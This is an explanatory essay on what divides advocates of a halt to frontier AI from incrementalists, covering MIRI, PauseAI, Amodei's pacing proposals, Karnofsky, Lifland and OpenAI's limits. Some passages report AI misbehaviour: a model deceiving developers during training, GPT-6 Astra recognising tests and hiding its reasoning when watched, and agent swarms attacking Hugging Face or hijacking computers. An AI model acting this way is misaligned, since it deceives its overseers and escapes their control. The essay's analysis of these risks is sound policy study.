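# What divides advocates of an AI pause from those who favour incremental AI safety measures

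## Who the two camps are and what both accept

Pause advocates and incrementalists both think advanced AI could kill much of humanity or take control of the future away from it, but they disagree about what to do. Pause advocates want frontier AI development to stop, by agreement or by law, until developers can show that continuing is safe. Incrementalists work for partial measures while development continues, such as safety research, company rules, regulation and a slower pace. The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and beyond them superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both sides use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are.

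In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum about pausing AI development. The forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the entries in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. He wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world, so a pause should have been easy to agree on. Instead, the participants disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one could work, whether it would do any good if it did, and when it should start and end.

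Not everyone shared this common ground. David Manheim, one of the participants, was surprised to meet opponents of a pause who expected AI systems to turn out aligned by default, with no enforced safety mechanisms at all. But Nora Belrose, whose post against a pause drew most of the discussion, persuaded him that the two sides wanted much the same things and that nearly all of their disagreement was about what would happen. If that is right, it should be possible to separate the dispute into distinct beliefs about the world and ask how much depends on each.

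### What makes a belief a crux

A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion about what to do if they changed their mind about it. Most of the beliefs people disagree about are not cruxes. Suppose Ana wants AI development halted this year and Ben wants it to continue under safeguards. They disagree about how long Chinese companies would need to catch up with American ones if America stopped alone. Ana guesses three years and Ben guesses one. This is not a crux for Ana, because she wants a halt that binds China too, and she would still want it if she accepted Ben's figure.

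They also disagree about whether safety researchers need stronger models to make progress. Ben thinks they do, and this is his main reason for continuing development. The belief is a crux for him because he would join Ana if somebody convinced him that today's models would keep researchers busy for ten years. It may not be a crux for Ana, who might want a halt either way. Ana could also refute Ben's estimate about China without changing his mind.

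### What people mean by a pause

Alexander's March 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue. A supporter proposes a pause that America and China would both join and could each verify, and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot stop while China races ahead. Some readers thought this was a caricature. Alexander answered in the blog's *Open Thread 427* that there are good objections to a pause, but that public debate has mostly failed to get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

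The opponent in the dialogue means a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops without waiting for others. The supporter proposes a coordinated pause, in which the leading companies or countries stop together. A conditional pause takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a dangerous test result or a particular action by others. In March 2026, for example, the protest group StopTheRace.ai asked the big AI companies to promise to stop if every other AI company did the same. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed informally to something like this in principle, while Anthropic had expressed interest without making an explicit commitment. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) instead describes a pause in which one company stops first and resumes training if its pause does not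 lead others to stop.

Two further terms cover measures that fall short of a stop. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). A scaling policy is a company's published rules on which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases more capable models. Since a company that lacks the safeguards is supposed to wait, *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) presents such policies as a way to build agreement on conditional pausing among people who would never support an immediate stop.

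Advocates of a coordinated pause may differ widely, for example on how long it should last. The signatories of a well-known open letter of March 2023 asked for at least six months. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who teach at Berkeley and helped write an October 2026 working paper on the subject, described to Nautilus a stop of perhaps ten years. Karnofsky thought it plausible that the world should spend decades or more either paused or advancing in small steps with further pauses between them.

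They may also differ over what has to stop. A halt to building more powerful models would leave today's chatbots running, although many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine somebody switching off ChatGPT, as Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. The 2023 letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Karnofsky's ideal pause would also have stopped production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and research into better algorithms that can substitute for more hardware. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, mainly targets algorithms. In November 2026 he called for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Fithian and Holliday target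 chips. Under their plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones, whether a person or another AI does the training.

They also disagree about timing. In his review of the 2023 debate for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used the name "surgical pause" for one that would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the best models to study, and would be shorter than the leaders' advantage over their rivals. Manheim favoured a "regulatory pause", which would last until a government agency was ready to examine frontier models and approve smaller ones with little scrutiny. Others wanted a total stop. The 2023 letter requested a "simple pause" of about six months, starting immediately. Many of the debaters had signed the letter,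 but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple pause. Alexander attributed this to the letter being a compromise, which people signed to show support for one of the positions it lay between.

### From an immediate halt to continued development

The best-known positions still fall along a line, provided each is dated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on the dangers of superintelligence long before today's kind of model existed, is near the end that favours an immediate worldwide halt. Its researcher Aaron Scher, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), said in November 2026 that if humanity builds superintelligence with its current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". The protest group PauseAI has a similar position. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, complained to Alexander in 2023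 that he had taken the distinction between a simple pause and a regulatory one too much from her opponents. She wrote that most people who campaign for a pause want a long one, during which alignment research might succeed or good regulation might arrive, and nobody would die if alignment turned out to be impossible. The street movement is still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026, where Elmore spoke, at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

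Katja Grace (2026) is also at this end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she holds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops AI too much.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, falls somewhere between the two camps. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier research, with arrangements to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the pause would last a couple of years and quotes Kokotajlo as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

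Alexander is easy to put in the wrong camp. In a reply to critics, reproduced in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he says he would most prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause that the companies most concerned with alignment arrange among themselves. But in the autumn of 2026 he became the best-known critic of what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop whatever others do. Mowshowitz disagrees with him at length, but concedes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (thezvi) that the practical differences may be smaller than they first appear.

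Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote *We're Not Ready* in 2023, is harder still to place. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once, with regulation to back it. But he doubted that advocacy would achieve this. He thought it might lead to a "partial" pause, with some countries exempt or algorithmic research untouched, and he could not tell whether that would be good. So he worked on scaling policies, an incremental measure, although his own preference was close to that of a pause advocate. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and a commenter wondered how much that explained his choice.

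Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that safety was possible. In the same essay he argues for slowing down enough to get through the present period safely, and Anthropic had already moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reported that delay under the headline "A six-week pause", although Amodei rejects pausing.

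Belrose's position falls outside this range. In the comments under Belrose (2023), *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she wrote that she opposed even a global pause.

Few people in this dispute hold an extreme position. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Karnofsky and Alexander have all wanted some kind of coordinated stop, but they disagree about its terms, how likely it is, and what to do if it never happens. The division into camps is also based on what people would choose if they could have it. If it were based on how they spend their time, Karnofsky in 2023 would be in the same camp as Amodei.

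### How the dispute developed

The public argument began in March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, organised the letter asking for a six-month pause. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, few people expected either a voluntary slowdown or a government order, and neither happened. In September 2023 the EA Forum debate took place and Anthropic published the first company scaling policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own over the next eight months. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis. A month later the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence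 until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

The vocabulary changed in 2026. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which includes the text, thezvi credits the letter's success partly to this restraint and partly to the use of "pacing" instead of older words such as "pause" and "shutdown", because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or when to act.

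Amodei took up the word in September, in the first of his two essays on pacing, after a summer in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supported pacing, but Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Hours after Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

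### What both camps accept

Almost everyone on this spectrum thinks the risk is serious, including those who oppose a unilateral stop. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20% in 2023 and gave his overall probability of doom as 25% in 2026. In 2023, Karnofsky put the chance that misaligned AI would run the world at anywhere from 10% to 90% if developers reached sufficiently advanced systems soon and on something like the current path. Amodei gives no number in his November essay and objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. A pause advocate can agree with that and conclude that developers should stop.

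Both camps also accept that present methods are not enough for superintelligence. Scher says so outright. Karnofsky wrote that adequate protection would need information security that could take years to build and alignment breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. According to UA.News, Amodei explained Anthropic's own delay by saying that the next generation of models called for a higher standard of alignment and safety than the company had reached. But the camps disagree about whether developers can make up the shortfall as they go. Amodei believes they can. Alexander has put the chance of success above 90% for a really good version of his fallback plan, in which there is no global pause and safety-minded companies do the best they can, though he expects the real world to fall well short of that version. MIRI's researchers do not think patching along the way will be enough.

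The last shared premise is that a well-enforced global slowdown would have some value. Pause advocates hold this view, as do Karnofsky and Alexander, and Amodei's September plan makes little sense without it. But Amodei endorses slowing, with export controls on China kept in place, and regards an outright stop as undesirable even if it could be achieved. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a pause could last far longer than intended, as some supposedly temporary moratoria have, and saw this as a strong argument against most forms of pause. He was still willing to consider a licensing system for AI.

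## The case for halting frontier AI development

The case for a halt consists of four claims about the world and a conclusion about what to do. Supporters rely on the claims to different degrees, and some do not need all four.

| | Claim | Later sections that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence built with present methods would probably be disastrous. | How large the risk is and what a delay would be worth; How far evidence has changed minds |
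| 2 | Nobody can say in advance which model will be the dangerous one. | When a pause would need to begin |
| 3 | Partial measures do not buy enough time. | The case for reducing risk step by step; Whether safety research needs stronger models; Whether the AI companies' safety commitments can be relied on |
| 4 | A halt would be hard to achieve, but it is possible. | Whether governments would agree to a halt and could enforce it |
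| 5 | Therefore people who take the risk seriously should work for a halt now. | When a pause would need to begin; Whether progress would jump once a pause ended; Whether safety-minded companies and researchers should stop or stay |

### Superintelligence built with present methods would probably be disastrous

MIRI makes this claim in its strongest form. Its *Summary* of an international agreement it drafted in November 2025 calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superhuman AI using present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this to any company or group anywhere that uses "anything remotely like current techniques", in a sentence from their book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website.

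MIRI objects that developers are proceeding without knowing how to design a safe superintelligence. It does not say that this is impossible, and it wants a halt partly to give researchers time to work out how to do it.

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, summarised the usual reasoning in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. Very capable AI systems will probably have goals, because a system that can pursue an aim by itself is more useful than a tool that somebody has to operate. Those goals will probably be bad, in which case the systems will be good at bringing about things that people do not want.

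The argument depends mostly on its middle step, and Grace described two ways that step might come true. In the first, developers aim for human values but instil slightly different ones, and a world run on those turns out to be nearly worthless to people. In the second, training produces a system that has more or less arbitrary goals and understands its own situation, so it deceives its developers by behaving as they want for as long as that serves its goals. Good behaviour during development would then be very weak evidence that the system is safe.

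Grace laid out the argument to test it, and she doubted parts of it. Many people who want a halt think disaster is much less likely than MIRI does. In November 2026, Scher himself cited to TVW an AI Impacts survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at something like 10%.

### Nobody can say in advance which model will be the dangerous one

If superintelligence is the only deadly form of AI, developers could in principle continue development until just before they reach it. To do that safely, they would have to recognise the last safe model when they had it.

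Recent tests of whether frontier models are safe have not been reassuring. Rodriguez describes the safety testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which researchers found that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested. This made its good behaviour hard to interpret. The researchers also relied on its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, but Astra wrote much less of this when told that somebody was reading. They informed OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

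The people whose job was to determine whether Astra was dangerous could not do so, even though they were examining a finished model. Predicting the properties of a model that nobody has trained yet is harder.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on 1 December 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but he expects disputed judgement calls whenever they use it. He has more faith in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, since a cap applies whether or not anyone can prove that a particular model is unsafe.

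MIRI's draft agreement leaves a wide margin for uncertainty about how much computation a lethal system would need. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of the estimated figure for GPT-4. It also restricts research into better algorithms, because they reduce the computation such a system would need. A limit that is safe today might therefore not be safe in five years.

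In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace suggested trying to prevent the building of potentially ruinous machines "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous". On this view, uncertainty about the danger is a reason to stop, and people who want to continue have to resolve it first.

### Partial measures do not buy enough time

This claim compares the time that safety work needs with the time that partial measures provide. Lifland gives estimates of both.

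He thinks that getting the risk very low would take "many years of slowdown". He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI systems speed up the research. MIRI is more pessimistic, and its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* argues that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to identify adequate solutions. Part of the difficulty is that a programme could produce many proposed solutions and still have no reliable way to pick one that works.

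For comparison, Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the measures that Amodei had endorsed the day before. The most ambitious was the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland assumed, generously, that it would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. In the model, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic had also committed to trying a 14-day version on its own. If the company continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

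Anthropic's six-week delay to its next large training run gained the least time, about two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Research continued during the delay, so the company presumably lost little beyond starting the run later.

These medians come from very wide distributions and from a group that wants a pause, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to close the gap between a few months and many years. Lifland still supports the measures. He calls the longer waiting period a good first step, sees some value in practising the shorter one, and backs mandatory testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He objects to the belief, which he finds in Amodei's essay, that a domestic slowdown could be enough to make the risk very small.

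Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far shorter than the safety work would require, so the United States would lose its lead before finishing that work if it slowed down alone. MIRI likewise says that domestic oversight, "mirrored by a few close allies, will not suffice". Companies within a country face similar pressure, and Rodriguez notes that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

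### A halt would be hard to achieve, but it is possible

Supporters of a halt usually concede that governments would not agree to one today. They argue that this could change quickly, because no government gains from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are unsure whether world leaders will come to believe the facts about AI, but write that if leaders do, "we do not think it's actually unrealistic to stop this suicide race".

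MIRI responds to the objection that political will is lacking by arguing that the will to enact a policy often appears suddenly. A near miss or a surge of public support for regulation could bring it about. MIRI also expects countries to move toward a ban in steps. In its sketch, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can check.

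At least for now, a halt could be enforced through the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from a single supplier, ASML. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* explains that the academics proposing inference-only chips rely on the same bottleneck.

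Part of the disagreement over whether a halt is feasible is about how to persuade people. In his review of the book for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that incrementalists prefer a moderate tone because it keeps them on good terms with industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might turn against AI if somebody stated the case plainly. If MIRI is right, a halt looks less likely than it should because so many people who want one are asking for something smaller.

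### Why start now

Someone could accept the case for a pause and still want to wait until AI is roughly as capable as people, when it could help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that waiting would make a pause harder to achieve. By "human level" he means AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such systems would be worth a great deal of money, and the companies that owned them would lobby hard against a pause.

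AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, which would make it easier to cheat on a pause. Dickens expects AI to be better at capabilities research than at safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure and AI tends to do well at tasks with measurable results. Work that once took a team of PhDs might then need only one person in a garage with access to the latest model, who would be much harder for inspectors to find than a data centre.

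Dickens also distrusts the plan for responsible companies to keep their lead until the last moment and then use it to work on safety. At that point, a company would have to choose between an uncertain disaster if it continued and a certain loss of profit if it stopped, knowing that a rival might cause the disaster anyway. He does not expect anyone to assess the risk rationally under that pressure. Because laws and treaties take years, even a campaign that starts immediately may not succeed before AI reaches human level.

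Until governments are willing to halt frontier AI development, MIRI wants them to at least build what it calls the "off-switch", the systems and infrastructure that a lasting ban would require, so that a ban is possible when they decide on one.

### What each version needs

MIRI makes the most far-reaching demand. Abecassis, who works on its treaty proposals, describes it as "an immediate and decisive halt" to advancing the frontier of general AI. Narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis could continue. MIRI's case depends on a strong form of the claim that partial measures fail, one that rules out a purely national response. It also depends on a halt being possible, because MIRI regards the alternative as near-certain ruin. MIRI has little need to show that a halt would require only small sacrifices, since very large ones would be justified if catastrophe is the most likely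 result of continuing.

PauseAI and PauseAI US, which are separate organisations with different leaders, also want a global pause. The American group campaigns for a treaty to stop frontier development until it is safe to proceed, and its director, Holly Elmore, defended that aim in a mid-2026 interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Elmore put the probability of doom at perhaps 50 to 60%, but said her position did not depend on disaster being more likely than not. She considers the present risk "intolerable" even if humanity may get lucky. The difficulty of recognising a dangerous model matters more to her than the odds of disaster, since she wants the world to wait until developers can show that their models are safe.

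Elmore has another reason for wanting a halt, which would apply even if alignment turned out to be easy. She objects to AI companies deciding, without elected governments, who will control a transformed world, and calls this "a coup of everyone on Earth". Her work has accordingly moved from protests outside company offices in San Francisco to Washington, where her group helps voters talk to their representatives. The political feasibility of a halt is therefore central to her version of the case.

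Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to secure an international slowdown. One model for the deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote and which has the world delay superintelligence until 2040. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

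Because of that last step, Lifland still has a plan if he is wrong about whether China would agree. The step also separates him from SURA, which Alexander (2026) criticises in *Against SURA* for having no plan if the race continues. Lifland's argument does depend on the claim about partial measures, because if a year or two of domestic pacing were enough to make superintelligence safe, he would have little reason to stop first and negotiate afterwards. It does not require disaster to be probable, because he would accept only a very small risk.

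Grace's version of the case relies on the fewest of the four claims. In a November 2026 post, she argues that the people around her worry too much about over-regulation, which she thinks would do tiny harm compared with regulating too little. She is not very worried about badly designed rules either, because she thinks they would usually slow things down by accident, which she considers a small harm.

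The case for a halt can rest on modest assumptions. Suppose that carrying on has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the figure from the survey that Scher cites, and that a halt would cut that chance in half. The halt then removes five percentage points of risk, which makes it worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than twenty times as bad as the halt itself. That is a low threshold for someone who thinks catastrophe means the death of everyone. Grace's argument therefore does not require disaster to be probable, and in 2023 she said it seemed reasonably plausible to her that AI systems would end up without terrible goals. Nor does it require partial measures to be inadequate, because it favours a clumsy regulation over none. It does assume that a halt would do limited harm, and she considers the risk of a pause that never ends to be low.

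## The case for reducing risk step by step

An incrementalist can agree that a worldwide halt would be worth having and still think that campaigning for one is the wrong choice. The reasoning runs like this:

1. How dangerous advanced AI becomes depends on how developers build it and how governments oversee them.
2. Developers learn to make AI safe by working on real systems.
3. If only the careful developers stop, careless ones take the lead.
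4. Partial rules are obtainable now, and governments can tighten them later.
5. Therefore people who take the risk seriously should build safeguards now and slow development where they can.

### The risk depends on how developers build AI

Amodei begins his November essay with the premise that the risks of AI depend on how people build and manage it. In his account, whether somebody can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether anyone will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

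Few pause advocates would deny that care makes a difference, but MIRI expects careful and careless companies alike to fail. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei assumes, without much argument, that good engineering and moderate caution will also be enough for future ones.

An incrementalist who thinks a halt is not achievable needs to claim only that more care reduces risk, but one who would reject an achievable halt, as Amodei would, needs the much stronger claim that developers can make the risk acceptably small without it.

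### Developers learn by working on real systems

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

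In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky gives two reasons for coming to favour a worldwide pause. He thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of the time, and that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks from a model only modestly bigger.

The two men disagree over dates, but more importantly, both treat the usefulness of existing models as a reason to slow down or stop. If researchers still have much to learn from today's models, they could stop building new ones and study those. The usefulness of existing models favours continued development only if researchers could learn things from stronger models that they cannot learn from the existing ones. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made this case in 2023, arguing that pausing later would greatly help alignment research because researchers would spend the pause working with more powerful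 models.

### If only the careful stop, the careless take the lead

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds the first superintelligence and 40% if a careless one does. If both companies continue and are equally likely to get there first, the overall risk is 25%. If the careful company stops alone, the risk is 40%, unless its example or the extra time makes the careless company safer. Stopping alone therefore reduces the overall risk only if it brings the careless company's figure below 25%.

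The result depends on how much the company's care reduces the risk. If the figure for the careful company were 35%, continuing would leave the overall risk at 37.5%, and stopping would be worthwhile even if it achieved very little. This is roughly MIRI's view.

Among careless developers, Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he estimates that American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which leaves little room for the United States to pause alone. But each month of an American pause might shrink that lead by less than a month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and could steal American algorithms and models.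 Weaker American models would give them less to copy.

The premise does not count against a coordinated pause, because careless developers would stop too. An incrementalist who relies on the premise must also believe that such a pause cannot be achieved, or that it would be bad for some other reason.

### Partial rules are obtainable now and can grow stricter

The regulation Anthropic asked for became stricter during 2026. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and said that more aggressive regulation might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposed framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either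 earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs of 10^24 operations, a tenth of Anthropic's threshold.

By November Amodei had added the compulsory waiting period. These are requests, not laws, but some partial rules exist. California passed a frontier AI law in 2025, and New York has a similar one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei wants both strengthened.

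It is less clear whether there is time to tighten weak laws. In his June essay, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same period AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, a weak law passed in 2027 might still be in force when superintelligence arrives. Slow legislation is also a problem for a halt, and incrementalists can reply that a modest law would at least provide the inspectors and reporting duties that a stricter one would need.

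A weak rule can also get in the way of a strong one. A federal law that overrides state laws, for example, prevents states from setting stricter rules. In his November essay, Amodei therefore calls for a federal law that would mainly set minimum standards, but Diario TI notes that an Anthropic draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. In 2023, Karnofsky similarly worried that governments might treat company scaling policies as sufficient, but he thought the risk was worth taking. He expected people to see the policies as a minimum if there were strong political support for going further. Without that support, he thought getting the industry to accept conditional pauses would be a major gain.

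### Conditional pauses in 2023

Karnofsky wanted a coalition that included people who did not share his fears. Some thought catastrophic risks were far-fetched, some thought safety work would keep up, and others cared most about keeping America ahead. All of them could agree that companies should stop if a model proved dangerous, since anyone who expected the danger never to appear would give up nothing by agreeing. Karnofsky also thought good regulation would be very hard to design, so he wanted companies to make a first attempt that others could learn from. He said explicitly that scaling policies alone were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

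He thought some partial pauses were better than others. An American law against training runs larger than those of the time would probably be good, he thought, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement, provided it had broad public support. It would send a valuable signal to other countries. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either opinion.

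Shah preferred a conditional pause for somewhat different reasons. He proposed that regulators set a threshold using standard tests. If a model crossed it, the developer would have to stop until it could show that the danger would not materialise. One possible test measured whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer might have to pause if its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

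He expected a conditional pause to last longer than an immediate one, because evidence of danger would accumulate and make people more willing to stop. It would also be easier to introduce, since nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. He recognised that an immediate pause is simpler to explain and harder to game, but considered these advantages minor. To reduce the risk of stopping too late, regulators could set the threshold for a pause very low.

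Shah also wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change his view of pausing, because he was judging a pause against the alternative. His position therefore depends on whether tests can detect danger in time. GPT-6 Astra could often tell that it was being tested, which makes timely detection harder to believe in than it was in 2023, at least where a test depends on the model's honest cooperation. Shah tentatively thought the best outcome would be a worldwide ban, perhaps with one closely monitored government project, but he set it aside as unrealistic.

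### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI's contribution to building its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

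His November essay sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI and Parekh describe them in detail:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
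- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency decided so, before using a much more capable model for anything but safety work on its successors.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

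Parekh thinks the powers to block training together come close to a licence to train. They could stop a model even if it posed no imminent risk, which brings Amodei's plan nearer to a conditional pause than his rejection of pausing suggests. But the essay proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say how often a company would have to stop.

In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. He and Lifland, who prefers the cap, disagree largely about how far anyone can trust the tests.

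Critics who want a halt think this approach is too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 after he learned that Anthropic's own waiting period would be 14 days. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

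### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In 2023 OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not think anyone could safely prevent superintelligence. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. But on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, although they still want to build smarter AI, they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

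Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman think the limits would be needed even if alignment succeeded, because people might be unable to control a perfectly aligned system that was vastly beyond their understanding.

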